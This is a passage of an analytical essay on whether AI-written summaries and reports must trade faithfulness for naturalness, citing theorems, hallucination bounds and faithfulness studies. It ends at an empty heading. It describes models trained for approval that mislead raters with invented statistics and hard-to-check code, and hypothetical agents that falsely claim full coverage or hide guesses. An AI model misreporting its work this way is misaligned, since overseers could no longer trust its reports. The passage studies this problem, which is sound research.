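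A more sensible standard is what competent people would write about the same programs, which does depend on the source. Flamich and colleagues concede that a source-dependent standard may make sense outside translation, and they proved a second theorem for that case. In this theorem, *R* is the distribution of human translations of the same texts, and the source must not fully determine the translation. Under those conditions, no error measure can guarantee that the most accurate system stays natural when the mix of texts changes slightly. The theorem directly extends Blau and Michaeli's result about non-invertible degradation.

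Summaries easily meet the condition, because two reviewers will word the same finding differently even if both have the whole record. The consequences depend on how error is measured. If the measure is similarity to one reviewer's text, a system that varies its wording as people do will lose accuracy whenever its words differ from that reviewer's, but an overseer has no reason to care about that loss. If the measure is the number of claims the record does not support, every faithful report has an error of zero. As long as people's own reports are faithful, a system that writes what a randomly chosen person would write about the same log makes no errors and is also perfectly natural. The theorem still holds, but only because some other error-free system, such as one that fills in the same template every time, is unnatural. It does not imply that a system must become less faithful to avoid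 the template.

Naturalness conflicts with faithfulness only if the reports that set the standard for naturalness contain claims that the writer's record does not support. This could happen if people embellished those reports or knew things that the writer does not.

This separates three situations. The writer may have the whole record but too little space to report it. The record may have gaps when the reader expects it to be complete. Or training may have rewarded the writer for winning approval, whatever the record contains.

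### The whole record and a short page

Kalai and Vempala (2023) argue in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that some errors are unavoidable, but they see no clear statistical reason why a model must make errors about a document it has been given. An agent with its complete log in view can check each sentence of a draft summary against the log and discard the draft if it fails. Models do misreport documents they have in front of them, but the cause must then be limited ability or bad incentives, which better models or better training could in principle remove.

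A length limit is different, because it forces some loss on even a perfect writer. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, studies how much error a given amount of compression requires. Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapted it to summaries. In ordinary compression only the decompressed result has to make sense, but people read a summary in its compressed form, so Arda and Yener measure error between the summary *S* and the text *T* directly. Their limit is

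*R(D) = min I(S; T | length of T) / L, subject to E[d(S, T)] ≤ D*

where *I* is the information that the summary carries about the text beyond its length, *L* is the average length of a text, and *d* is any measure of dissimilarity. They proved that a summarizer with an average error of at most *D* cannot shorten texts to less than the fraction *R(D)* of their length. (The bound is very slightly looser if the length of the summaries varies.) In their toy example, with four equally likely texts of four letters each, the best summaries have an average error of 0.75 at a quarter of the original length, 0.25 at half and zero at three-quarters.

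The bound covers any kind of dissimilarity, so it does not distinguish omissions from errors. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) isolates omission by plotting the share of questions about a document that a summary leaves unanswered at each length. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) compares language models' summaries in a similar way, using a measure of fidelity based on a hierarchy of the source's content. A length limit makes only omission unavoidable, since a writer who runs out of room can always stop rather than write something false.

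A summary can still mislead by leaving things out. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model condense 300 sections of large American companies' quarterly filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models judged each company's prospects as bearish, neutral or bullish, once from the full text and once from the summary. The summary changed the judgement for 31.5% of the filings. Rereading the full text changed it for 7.0%, so most of the changes came from the compression. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. Adding the missing context back to summaries that had changed a judgement restored the original judgement in 37% of cases, compared with 16–19% for adding the same number of random or boilerplate facts.

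Omitted context therefore explains part of the effect but probably not all of it. The summaries could also have been much better for their length. When Lee and colleagues told the model to keep the qualifications each point needed, the share of changed judgements fell to 21.2% at almost the same length. The readers in this experiment were AI models, and people might react differently.

Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, added realism to Shannon's theory by defining *R(D, P)* as the lowest bit rate at which a system can keep its average error within *D* and its outputs within a distance *P* of real data. For squared error, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, proved that perfect realism at a fixed bit rate exactly doubles the lowest possible error whenever the symbols in the data are independent of each other, even if their values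 do not follow a bell curve. They also proved that the best way to compress the data is the same whether or not the output has to look real, so all the extra error arises when the system rebuilds a full-sized picture from the compressed file. Yang and Mandt (2026), in *Advances in Diffusion-Based Generative Compression*, describe this rebuilding as a restoration problem.

An image decoder has to invent detail because it must return a picture of the original size. A summary can be shorter than its source, so it is more like the compressed file than the rebuilt picture. But some agents condense their earlier work into notes to free up working memory, then write their final report from those notes. If that report has to be as detailed as one written from the full log, the agent has to rebuild detail that the notes have lost. This isn't necessary if the agent writes a one-page summary directly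 from the log or if the overseer receives the notes themselves.

### A gap in the record and a report without one

Suppose an agent writes incident reports for an online service, working only from a log. Faulty updates (cause A) cause 60% of incidents, and hardware failures (cause B) cause the other 40%. The log omits the cause for a random 30% of incidents. The human reports that set the standard always name a cause, perhaps because the engineers who wrote them could inspect the machines.

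This example meets the conditions of the restoration theorem because several originals remain possible for each gap, the writer has no other information, and the standard comes from reports without gaps. Out of 100 incidents, the log records A as the cause of 42 and B as the cause of 28. A caused 18 of the remaining 30 and B caused 12, but the agent cannot tell which incidents had which cause. The table compares four ways of handling the gaps by their total variation distance from human reports.

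| What the agent writes for the 30 gaps | Reports giving A / B / no cause | Distance from human reports | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not recorded" every time | 42 / 28 / 30 | 0.30 | 0% |
| A for 18, "not recorded" for 12 | 60 / 28 / 12 | 0.12 | 7.2% |
| A every time | 72 / 28 / 0 | 0.12 | 12% |
| A for 18 and B for 12, at random | 60 / 40 / 0 | 0 | 14.4% |

The last row shows posterior sampling. Its 18 guesses of A are wrong 40% of the time and its 12 guesses of B are wrong 60% of the time, so each group adds 7.2 errors. Always guessing A produces fewer errors but too many guesses of A.

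Always guessing A is not on the trade-off curve, however. The agent can get equally close to human reports with only 7.2% false reports if it stops guessing once A has reached its usual share of 60% and writes "not recorded" for the rest. Any further guess of A replaces an unusual "not recorded" with a surplus A, which adds errors without making the reports more natural. Along the trade-off curve, each percentage point of naturalness adds 0.4 points of false reports until the distance has fallen to 0.12. After that the agent has to start guessing B, and each point adds 0.6, so the last gains in naturalness add the most errors per point, as in restoration.

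These figures include only wrong causes. Correct guesses are unfaithful too, so an agent that fills every gap makes 30 unsupported claims per 100 reports, whichever method it uses.

The assumption that gaps occur at random also matters a great deal. Suppose hardware failures tend to stop the logging, so that all 30 missing causes are B. The log then has 60 cases of A and 10 of B, and an agent that learns from it will guess A whenever the cause is missing. All 30 guesses will be wrong, so 30% of its reports will be false.

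A reader would struggle to notice any of this from the reports alone. If the agent always guesses A, the best observer can tell one of its reports from a human report only 56% of the time. An observer who counted the causes across 100 reports would be right about 90% of the time. Hamdi, Wagner and Gündüz (2025), in *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism*, developed a theory of compression around a critic who inspects single outputs or batches instead of whole distributions. That is closer to an overseer's position. To someone who reads one report at a time, a writer can seem natural without getting the overall proportions right.

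The conflict disappears, without any change to the log or the agents, if readers treat "not recorded" as normal in a report. If human reporters also write it whenever the log lacks a cause, their reports follow the proportions 42, 28 and 30. The agent that always abstains then matches these proportions exactly and makes no errors, while the agent that always guesses A is at a distance of 0.30.

Reports differ from photographs mainly because a report can say that something is unknown and still read normally, as accident investigators' and doctors' reports routinely do. A photo restoration program could leave an uncertain region grey, but the result would look wrong because ordinary photographs do not have grey patches. A writer can also give the odds without inventing anything: "The log does not record the cause; about 60% of incidents come from faulty updates." An organization can therefore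 remove the conflict between plausibility and faithfulness in reports by changing what it expects of them, but it cannot do the same for photographs.

### Why calibrated language models make things up

A language model can also have gaps in what it learned. Kalai and Vempala considered statements such as "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". Someone who has not seen the fact cannot use any rule to confirm or refute such a statement. Kalai and Vempala assumed that the training data contains no false statements and at most one such fact per document, that possible falsehoods far outnumber facts, and that there is no way to tell which unseen statements are more likely to be true.

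They also assumed that the model is *calibrated*. Roughly, this means that among statements the model produces with a given probability, the average frequency in real text matches that probability. Under these assumptions, with at least 99% probability over the training data,

*hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n*

Here *M* is the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, *F* is the number of facts, *H* is the number of possible falsehoods and *n* is the number of training documents. A perfectly calibrated model will produce falsehoods at least 49% of the time if half the facts appear exactly once, there are a million falsehoods for each fact and the model has trained on a million documents.

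The bound uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If half the facts in a large sample appear only once, about half of the next facts will be new. A calibrated model has to assign a similar amount of probability to statements that were not in its training data. Because it cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, nearly all of that probability goes to false statements.

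As in image restoration, the argument assumes that some information is irretrievably missing and that the standard comes from texts whose writers had it. Kalai and Vempala point out that a model is unlikely to stop and write that it has no idea, because such retractions are rare in its training data. Human reports that always name a cause have the same effect in the incident example. But Kalai and Vempala's setting has no degraded record, or even a prompt, so the falsehoods are about the world rather than a document. Calibration is also a weaker requirement than perfect naturalness, since a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would be calibrated. The bound does not make errors unavoidable for facts that appear many times in the training data, or for anything that follows from a rule, such as arithmetic.

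Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They turned a language model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. On a test set made up half of valid statements and half of errors, a model that never produced errors and was also calibrated would classify almost perfectly. For facts such as strangers' birthdays no classifier can do that, so a calibrated model must produce errors. The bound is

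*error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ*

where *V* is the largest number of valid answers to any question, *E* is the smallest number of wrong ones, and *δ* measures miscalibration at the threshold. The 2 comes from the half-and-half test set and has nothing to do with the doubling of squared error in restoration. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

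This does not make hallucination inevitable, despite the earlier paper's title. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated as a model of text. Similarly, the agent that always wrote "not recorded" made no errors but had a distance of 0.30. The bound applies to *base models*, which developers have trained only to predict text. The assistants that write reports have had further training, which can reduce both hallucination and calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4, for instance, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before this training and less so afterwards.

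### What silence costs

Further training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its grading scale could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

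Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses *t/(1 − t)* points, which is nine points at a threshold of 0.9. Answering then has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above *t*.

The same calculation applies to the incident reports. Suppose a false cause does the overseer 1 unit of harm and "not recorded" does *s* units, for instance because someone has to inspect the machine. A guess of A is wrong 40% of the time, so its expected harm is 0.4, and guessing is better than writing "not recorded" if *s* is more than 0.4. In general, guessing is better when the probability of being right is above a threshold of *1 − s*, which is 0.6 at the break-even point here. A benchmark that scores abstaining no better than a wrong answer sets *s* to 1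 and the threshold to zero.

When giving no answer would have serious consequences, an agent is justified in guessing, but not in hiding that it is guessing. If someone has to order a replacement part tonight, they need to know both the agent's best guess and that it has a 40% chance of being wrong. A guess with an explicit probability gives them both, but the usual benchmarks score it no higher than the guess alone.

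As in restoration, information is missing here, but the output isn't judged on realism. A model that maximizes its test score has no reason to reproduce the right proportions of A and B, so it will always guess A instead of sampling. The difference would be visible in a large collection of reports, because a model that samples would name rare causes as often as they occur, while one that maximizes its score would name them only when they are in the record.

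### Writing for approval

A benchmark at least rewards correct answers, but training on approval rewards whatever the rater likes. The restoration theorem, by contrast, has a fixed target distribution. A writer seeking approval may have complete information and still produce text far from any human distribution.

In the incident example, suppose the agent starts by filling gaps by posterior sampling, and raters prefer reports that blame the hardware supplier. Suppose also that, in the formula of Yuan and colleagues, this preference makes the exponential factor three times as large for B as for A. The agent will then name B in about 67% of the gaps instead of 40%. The share of false reports rises from 14.4% to 16%, and the distance from human reports rises from 0 to 0.08. The agent has become both less accurate and less natural, so it has moved away from the trade-off curve. The same reward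 will also strengthen any tendency the agent has to write B where the log gives A.

Training on rater approval can also make reports more faithful. Suppose the agent initially writes "not recorded" for 5% of gaps, and raters value candour enough to make the factor for that answer ten times as large as for a named cause. After training, the agent will write "not recorded" for about 34% of gaps. If it divides its remaining guesses between A and B as before, the share of false reports falls from 13.7% to 9.4%. The same training method can therefore make reports more or less faithful, depending on what raters reward and whether they check the claims.

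## Studies that check summaries against their sources

A model that summarizes a document has the whole source, so nothing forces it to make unsupported claims. Documents are also the easiest kind of record for researchers to check. Studies of summaries therefore show how often models misreport a text they have in full, and whether freer wording goes with more errors. Both results depend heavily on how the researchers count errors.

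### Scoring a summary claim by claim

In the basic method, people read the source and the summary and mark whatever the source does not support. A finer version first splits the summary into *atomic claims*, each making a single point. The summary below is made up but adapted from model-written sentences that Ding and colleagues collected about a factory explosion in Zhangzhou, China.

> The factory was originally planned for Xiamen. The authorities moved it in 2007 because of pollution concerns. Its previous explosion, in July 2013, injured nobody.

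| Claim | What the article says | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The original plan was for Xiamen | The same | Supported |
| The authorities moved the factory because of pollution concerns | The same | Supported |
| They moved it in 2007 | The public backlash came in 2007; no date for the move | Unsupported |
| It had an explosion in July 2013 | The same | Supported |
| No other explosion came between that one and the latest | Nothing on this point | Unsupported, but other sources could settle it |
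| The 2013 explosion injured nobody | There were no reports of casualties | Disputable |

A strict checker accepts three of the six claims, or 50%. A lenient checker, who also accepts the last two, accepts five, or 83%. If they score whole sentences, the strict checker passes one of the three sentences and the lenient checker passes two. If they score whole summaries, both fail the summary. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without its unit, and the studies below use several different units.

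None of these scores reflects the summary's omission of the latest explosion, which was the news. To measure completeness, a checker has to list the source's key facts and count how many the summary includes. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, trained models with such a scorer. They point out that completeness and conciseness trade off when length is limited, and their models could favour either one on request while staying faithful.

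Human checking is slow and least reliable where errors are most common. In *FEQA* (2020), annotators agreed less often about the faithfulness of summaries that reworded their sources more. Researchers have tried several automatic substitutes, including *entailment models*, which are classifiers that predict whether one text implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. When Maynez and colleagues compared automatic scores with human faithfulness labels, an entailment model had a correlation of 0.43, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Scores based on similarity to a human-written summary stayed below 0.2. However, a summary can always pass an entailment check by copying the article's first sentence.

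Another method uses one model to write questions that the summary answers and a second model to answer them from the source. A mismatch between the answers suggests an error. In the test by Maynez and colleagues, the correlation was only 0.04, partly because a false summary can lead to a question that has the same answer in the source. One summary said that a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine". The question was what type of mine had collapsed, and the answer, "coal", matched the source.

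*Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.44 for a newer question-based method across two datasets, but about 0.26 within each. One dataset had far more errors than the other, so the pooled correlation is probably higher because the method could tell the datasets apart.

Many researchers now use a general language model as the judge. The best judge that Ding and colleagues tested was OpenAI's GPT-5 with access to relevant web pages. It caught 72% of unfaithful sentences, and 75% of the sentences it flagged were unfaithful. These figures may be slightly too high, since they had used GPT-5 and four other models to look for mistakes in the human labels. The figures imply that the judge wrongly flagged about 5% of faithful sentences, which matters a lot when errors are rare. If a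 model wrote 3% of its sentences unfaithfully, this judge would flag about 7% of its sentences, and two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also reports that both specialized detectors and AI judges still struggle to detect unfaithful summaries. It proposes FaithJudge, which shows an AI judge several human-labeled summaries of an article before it evaluates another summary of the same article.

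### One-sentence news summaries

Maynez and colleagues studied XSum, a dataset of BBC articles whose creators removed each article's opening sentence and used it as the summary. Three trained annotators checked four systems' summaries of 500 articles, along with the BBC's own sentences. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three marked the same word as unsupported.

The four systems hallucinated in 73% to 79% of their summaries, and 77% of the journalists' sentences failed the same test. The journalists knew more than the rest of the article contained, so the names, dates and background they added to the opening sentence were probably true. A system trained to imitate those sentences learns to add such details without having the information. The incident reports with missing causes present the same problem.

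Imitating the journalists' summaries made the systems less accurate. Only 7.8% of the best system's summaries were unfaithful but true. Some of the systems' errors also came from misinterpreting the article rather than from missing information. Between 17% and 20% of their summaries misrepresented something that was in the article, compared with 7% of the journalists'.

Only one of the four systems had been trained on a large body of general text before it was trained on summaries. It had the highest share of faithful summaries, 27% compared with 21% to 25% for the others, and its summaries were also the most similar to the journalists'. Maynez and colleagues then used an entailment model to pick, for each article, the best-supported of the four systems' summaries. This raised the faithful share to 31.5% but made the chosen summaries less similar to the journalists'. Training the entailment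 model on some of the human labels raised the faithful share slightly further and cut the loss of similarity by more than half.

### Whether freer wording brings more errors

Summaries that copy their source rarely misstate it, so a system can look more faithful just by copying more. Dreyer and colleagues wanted to vary the amount of copying while keeping the model the same. They changed how the model chose its words. Normally it looks for the summary *y* with the highest probability given the article *x*. They made it maximize

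*p(y | x) × ∏ λ(f), with λ(f) = 2^(−|f|²/h²)*

where the product runs over every passage *f* that the summary copies from the article, |*f*| is the passage's length in words and *h* sets the strength of the penalty. With *h* at 4, copying four words in a row halves the summary's score, and copying eight divides it by 16. Because the length is squared, a ten-word run costs far more than ten separate words: the first multiplies the score by 0.013 and the second by 0.65. Turning the penalty upside down rewards copying.

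The researchers measured rewording on a scale from 0%, for a summary of sentences copied in order, to nearly 100%. Four versions of a system called BART produced 10,200 summaries, 600 at each of several settings. For each summary, three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the faithfulness of one randomly chosen sentence. About 15% of the people who started the qualification test passed. The workers' faithfulness rates for seven earlier sets of summaries had a correlation of 0.88 with those of professional editors who had read the complete texts.

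| Training data | Rewording by human writers | Normal setting: rewording, faithful | Strongest penalty: rewording, faithful | Faithful at 50% rewording (trend line) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail news | 59.6% | 17.6%, 91.2% | 70.8%, 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 72.8% | 37.0%, 73.5% | 76.2%, 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 78.2% | 45.9%, 66.5% | 79.7%, 46.5% | 64.4% |
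| XSum | 87.8% | 80.8%, 45.3% | 88.3%, 40.7% | 56.7% |

More rewording led to more errors in every case, but at different rates. Over the full range of settings, faithfulness fell by about 3 points on CNN/Daily Mail, 4 on XSum and 6 on Multi-News for each extra 10 points of rewording. Faithfulness at similar amounts of rewording differed even more. At around 70% to 75% rewording, the CNN/Daily Mail model was faithful 77% of the time and the XSum model 52%.

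Dreyer and colleagues attribute the gap between the two Multi-News models to differences in their input. The human-written summaries covered whole groups of articles, so the model given only 500 words learned to include more material that was missing from its input. The XSum model had a similar problem because its input lacked the articles' opening sentences. The workers who checked its summaries did see those sentences, which may be one reason it scored better than the systems in the earlier study. But the two Multi-News models lost faithfulness at nearly the same pace, so missing input seems to explain how faithful each model was better than it explains how quickly that faithfulness declined.

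Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted a dataset of news headlines into four groups by how many of each headline's words came from the article, then trained one model on each group. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source and was faithful 72% of the time, while the one that copied most took 87% and was faithful 89% of the time. The four models' results form a curve showing how much faithfulness a system can gain from copying alone. An ordinary model trained on all the data fell below this curve, as did two published methods for improving faithfulness, which had raised their scores mainly by copying more.

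Ladhak and colleagues improved on this curve by choosing among the four models' headlines for each article. A trained classifier judged which headlines were faithful and picked the one that copied least. The chosen headlines took 65% of their words from the source, compared with 76% for the ordinary model, and were slightly more faithful (84.2% compared with 83.3%). When human judgements guided the choice, faithfulness reached 98% at a similar level of copying. Nearly every article therefore had a faithful headline among the four, and the difficulty was recognizing it.

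### Rewording as a measure of naturalness

These curves resemble the trade-off between accuracy and realism, but rewording is only one feature of natural text. A system that rewords more than people do also becomes less natural. The CNN/Daily Mail BART model normally reworded far less than the human writers, so a moderate penalty on copying made it more like them, while the strongest penalty made it reword more than they did. By interpolation between the measured settings, the model would have been faithful about 81% of the time, instead of 91%, if it had reworded exactly as much as the human writers.

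Readers' preferences were only loosely related to how much a summary reworded its source. Dreyer and colleagues asked raters which of two versions was more informative and which was more coherent. For CNN/Daily Mail, raters found the version with a moderate penalty for copying more informative (47% to 37%) and more coherent. For XSum, about 65% saw no difference. For Multi-News, raters found the normal version more informative and the reworded one more coherent.

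*BLooP* (Iyer and Caragea, 2026) pushed three small language models toward the source's wording by raising the score of any next word that would complete a two-word sequence from the source. Human evaluators found the summaries more faithful and no less readable. A summary can evidently stay closer to its source's wording without seeming worse, so a curve of errors against rewording is weak evidence of how much faithfulness a summary must lose to be plausible.

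### Error rates in recent models

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detectors, runs the best-known ongoing test. Its original leaderboard used about 1,000 articles. In August 2025, according to a copy on the software index Ecosyste.ms, the leading models hallucinated in 0.6% to 0.8% of summaries. Vectara replaced the test later that year because so many models had similar scores near the top. The new test has more than 7,700 articles from fields such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments). Its instructions forbid inference and outside knowledge and limit a summary to a fifth of the article's length. Refusals to summarize an article do not count as errors.

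The rates rose sharply. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while its new and far more capable Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated in 13.6% of summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for technical texts and tended to rise with article length. This may be partly because longer articles allow longer summaries, which contain more claims, and a single wrong claim makes the whole summary count as a failure. If each claim had a 0.5% chance of being wrong, about 5% of summaries with ten claims would contain an error, compared with about 18% of those with forty.

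Both versions of the leaderboard rely on Vectara's own detector, a model trained for the task. According to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), FaithJudge agrees with human labels much more closely than such detectors do, so some of the differences between models' scores may come from the detector's mistakes.

Ding and colleagues had people label 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They judged 3% of the sentences by Claude 3.5 Sonnet unfaithful, compared with 6% of those by GPT-5 and 32% of those by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. These rates are per sentence, so the 6% for GPT-5 is not directly comparable with Vectara's higher figure, which is per summary. The summaries averaged five sentences, and if errors were independent, about 27% of GPT-5 summaries of that length would contain at least one. The newest model in any of these tests dates from late 2025, so the rates may not hold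 for models released since.

### Conclusions that grow

Some unfaithful summaries contain no invented name or number. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) checked whether 4,900 summaries by ten models stated broader conclusions than the scientific texts they summarized. One trial had found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were taking other treatments. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. This sentence reads well, but it omits the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the time limit, and adds a claim that the drug is safe.

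Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it applied to a whole category without giving a quantity, moved a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. By this standard, 20 of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of those abstracts had one.

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also forbade inaccuracies |
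|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made three of the four models worse. Among all the models, newer ones often broadened conclusions more than older ones, although the Claude models never differed significantly from the original abstracts in this respect. Minimizing the randomness of the output cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that human raters reward confident, widely applicable answers during training, but they did not test this.

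They also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length articles with summaries of the same articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which summarizes medical research for doctors. The experts' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the original articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. In this respect, imitating the experts more closely would have made the models' summaries more faithful. Other writers, such as press officers, might set a worse example because they have reasons to exaggerate.

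The count is strict, however. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one kind of irregular heartbeat, and a model wrote that it "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats. Many readers would accept that change of tense as a normal way to report a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee judged only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether the evidence justified the broader claim.

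### Which inferences to allow

Ding and colleagues tried to measure how much depends on such choices. Their scheme has a class for sentences that are faithful on one reading and unfaithful on another, as well as the one for sentences that need outside knowledge. In an article about a Russian jet, Turkey said that the plane had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". A model wrote that Turkey had accused the jet of ignoring warnings to leave Syrian airspace. Annotators for an earlier benchmark had unanimously called this an unwanted hallucination, but Ding and colleagues classed it as ambiguous because "its" could refer to more than one country.

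The same annotators had all accepted a summary that dated a Booker Prize shortlist to 2014. The article said only that it was the prize's 46th year, so a reader would need outside knowledge to work out the date.

Across all models, 74% of sentences were faithful and 15% were unfaithful. Most of the rest needed outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. For GPT-5, 6% were unfaithful and 16% either needed outside knowledge or were ambiguous. Its error rate is therefore 6% if a checker accepts all of these uncertain sentences and 22% if the checker accepts none. That range is wider than most differences between leading models on a leaderboard.

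AI judges usually labelled sentences that needed outside knowledge as faithful, perhaps because they failed to distinguish their own knowledge from the source's content. An agent's report needs to be checked strictly against its source, because general knowledge cannot establish which files the agent opened. Strict checking could also save work. GPT-5 with web access marked more than 60% of sentences as explicitly supported and was wrong about less than 4% of those, so people could concentrate on the rest.

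### Whether newer models improve both

The early systems were far from any limit on how plausible and faithful a summary could be at once. On CNN/Daily Mail, BART and an older system called BottomUp reworded their sources to almost the same extent, but BART was faithful in 91% of cases, compared with 67% for BottomUp. In the XSum study, the system with the broadest training was both the most faithful and the most similar to human writers. Better models have therefore improved both plausibility and faithfulness, much as better image programs have improved on both of their corresponding measures.

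The pattern is less consistent among recent models. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared twelve ways of producing summaries on eight datasets. Nine used GPT-4.1, one with a plain prompt and eight with more elaborate procedures. The other three used models trained to reason before they answer, including GPT-5. Methods whose summaries were more similar to human-written ones tended to score lower on an automatic test of faithfulness, with a correlation of −0.69. GPT-5's summaries were the most faithful and among the least similar to human-written ones.

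Much of this correlation comes from the contrast between GPT-4.1 and the three reasoning models, which differ from it in many other ways. GPT-4.1 with the plain prompt also did well on both measures, so the elaborate procedures reduced faithfulness unnecessarily. Human-written summaries may also contain details missing from the source, as the BBC's did, and a model that leaves those details out will look less human because it is more faithful.

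Newer models can write summaries that are both more natural and more faithful than those of older models, so the older models had not reached any limit on combining the two. But a newer or more capable model is not reliably more faithful, as Gemini 3 Pro and the broadened medical conclusions show. The newer models' errors were also avoidable, since the models had the complete document.

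## Experiments that train models for approval

Newer models misreport documents even when they have the full text, and their training may be part of the cause. Preference training usually has three steps. Raters compare a model's responses and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the raters' choices, because asking people about every response would take too long. Finally, they adjust the first model so that the reward model scores its responses highly.

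A rater who cannot check the source record can reward a report only for what it says. Suppose an agent that has skipped some files claims full coverage in 20% of its reports and admits the gap in the other 80%. Raters without the log cannot tell that the claims of full coverage are false. Suppose also that their preference for complete-sounding reviews triples the exponential factor for those reports in the formula of Yuan and colleagues. After training, the agent will claim full coverage about 43% of the time, even though none of the raters wanted a false report.

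### Raters with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody asks the model to mislead. They used ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common form of preference training. In the reading task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test (34 on average). The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure approval and correctness separately.

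They trained two small models with 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task they used two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on arguments of this kind and one that had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users pick the better of two responses. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between the reward and human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two humans' verdicts.

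New raters then judged 250 problems per task without knowing whether an output came from before or after the training. The 35 readers had three minutes per problem and could see the passage. The 10 programmers, all university students, had ten minutes per problem and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
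|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase must come from how it presented its wrong answers.

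Before training, bad arguments were often easy to spot. One began by supporting answer A and ended by supporting B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. One rater who read made-up figures commented that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The model's earlier attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. Raters spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not making less effort.

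In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. Correctness rose, and wrong outputs misled raters far less often than after training for approval. Approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the reward covered the answer but not the argument, so the arguments were unconvincing and raters often chose "unsure". The control run suggests that the misleading outputs came from rewarding approval, not from further training in general.

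Most people would need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the time limit meant the raters could only search the passage. With more time, they might have done much better, though many overseers are just as hurried.

It is also unclear whether the first reward model received the passage. The description of the training data lists the question, the options and the argument as its input, but not the passage. If that is complete, the reward could depend only on how good an argument sounded. But the description also omits the passage from the writing model's input, and some of that model's arguments quoted the passage, so the description may be incomplete.

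### Apparent success in later models

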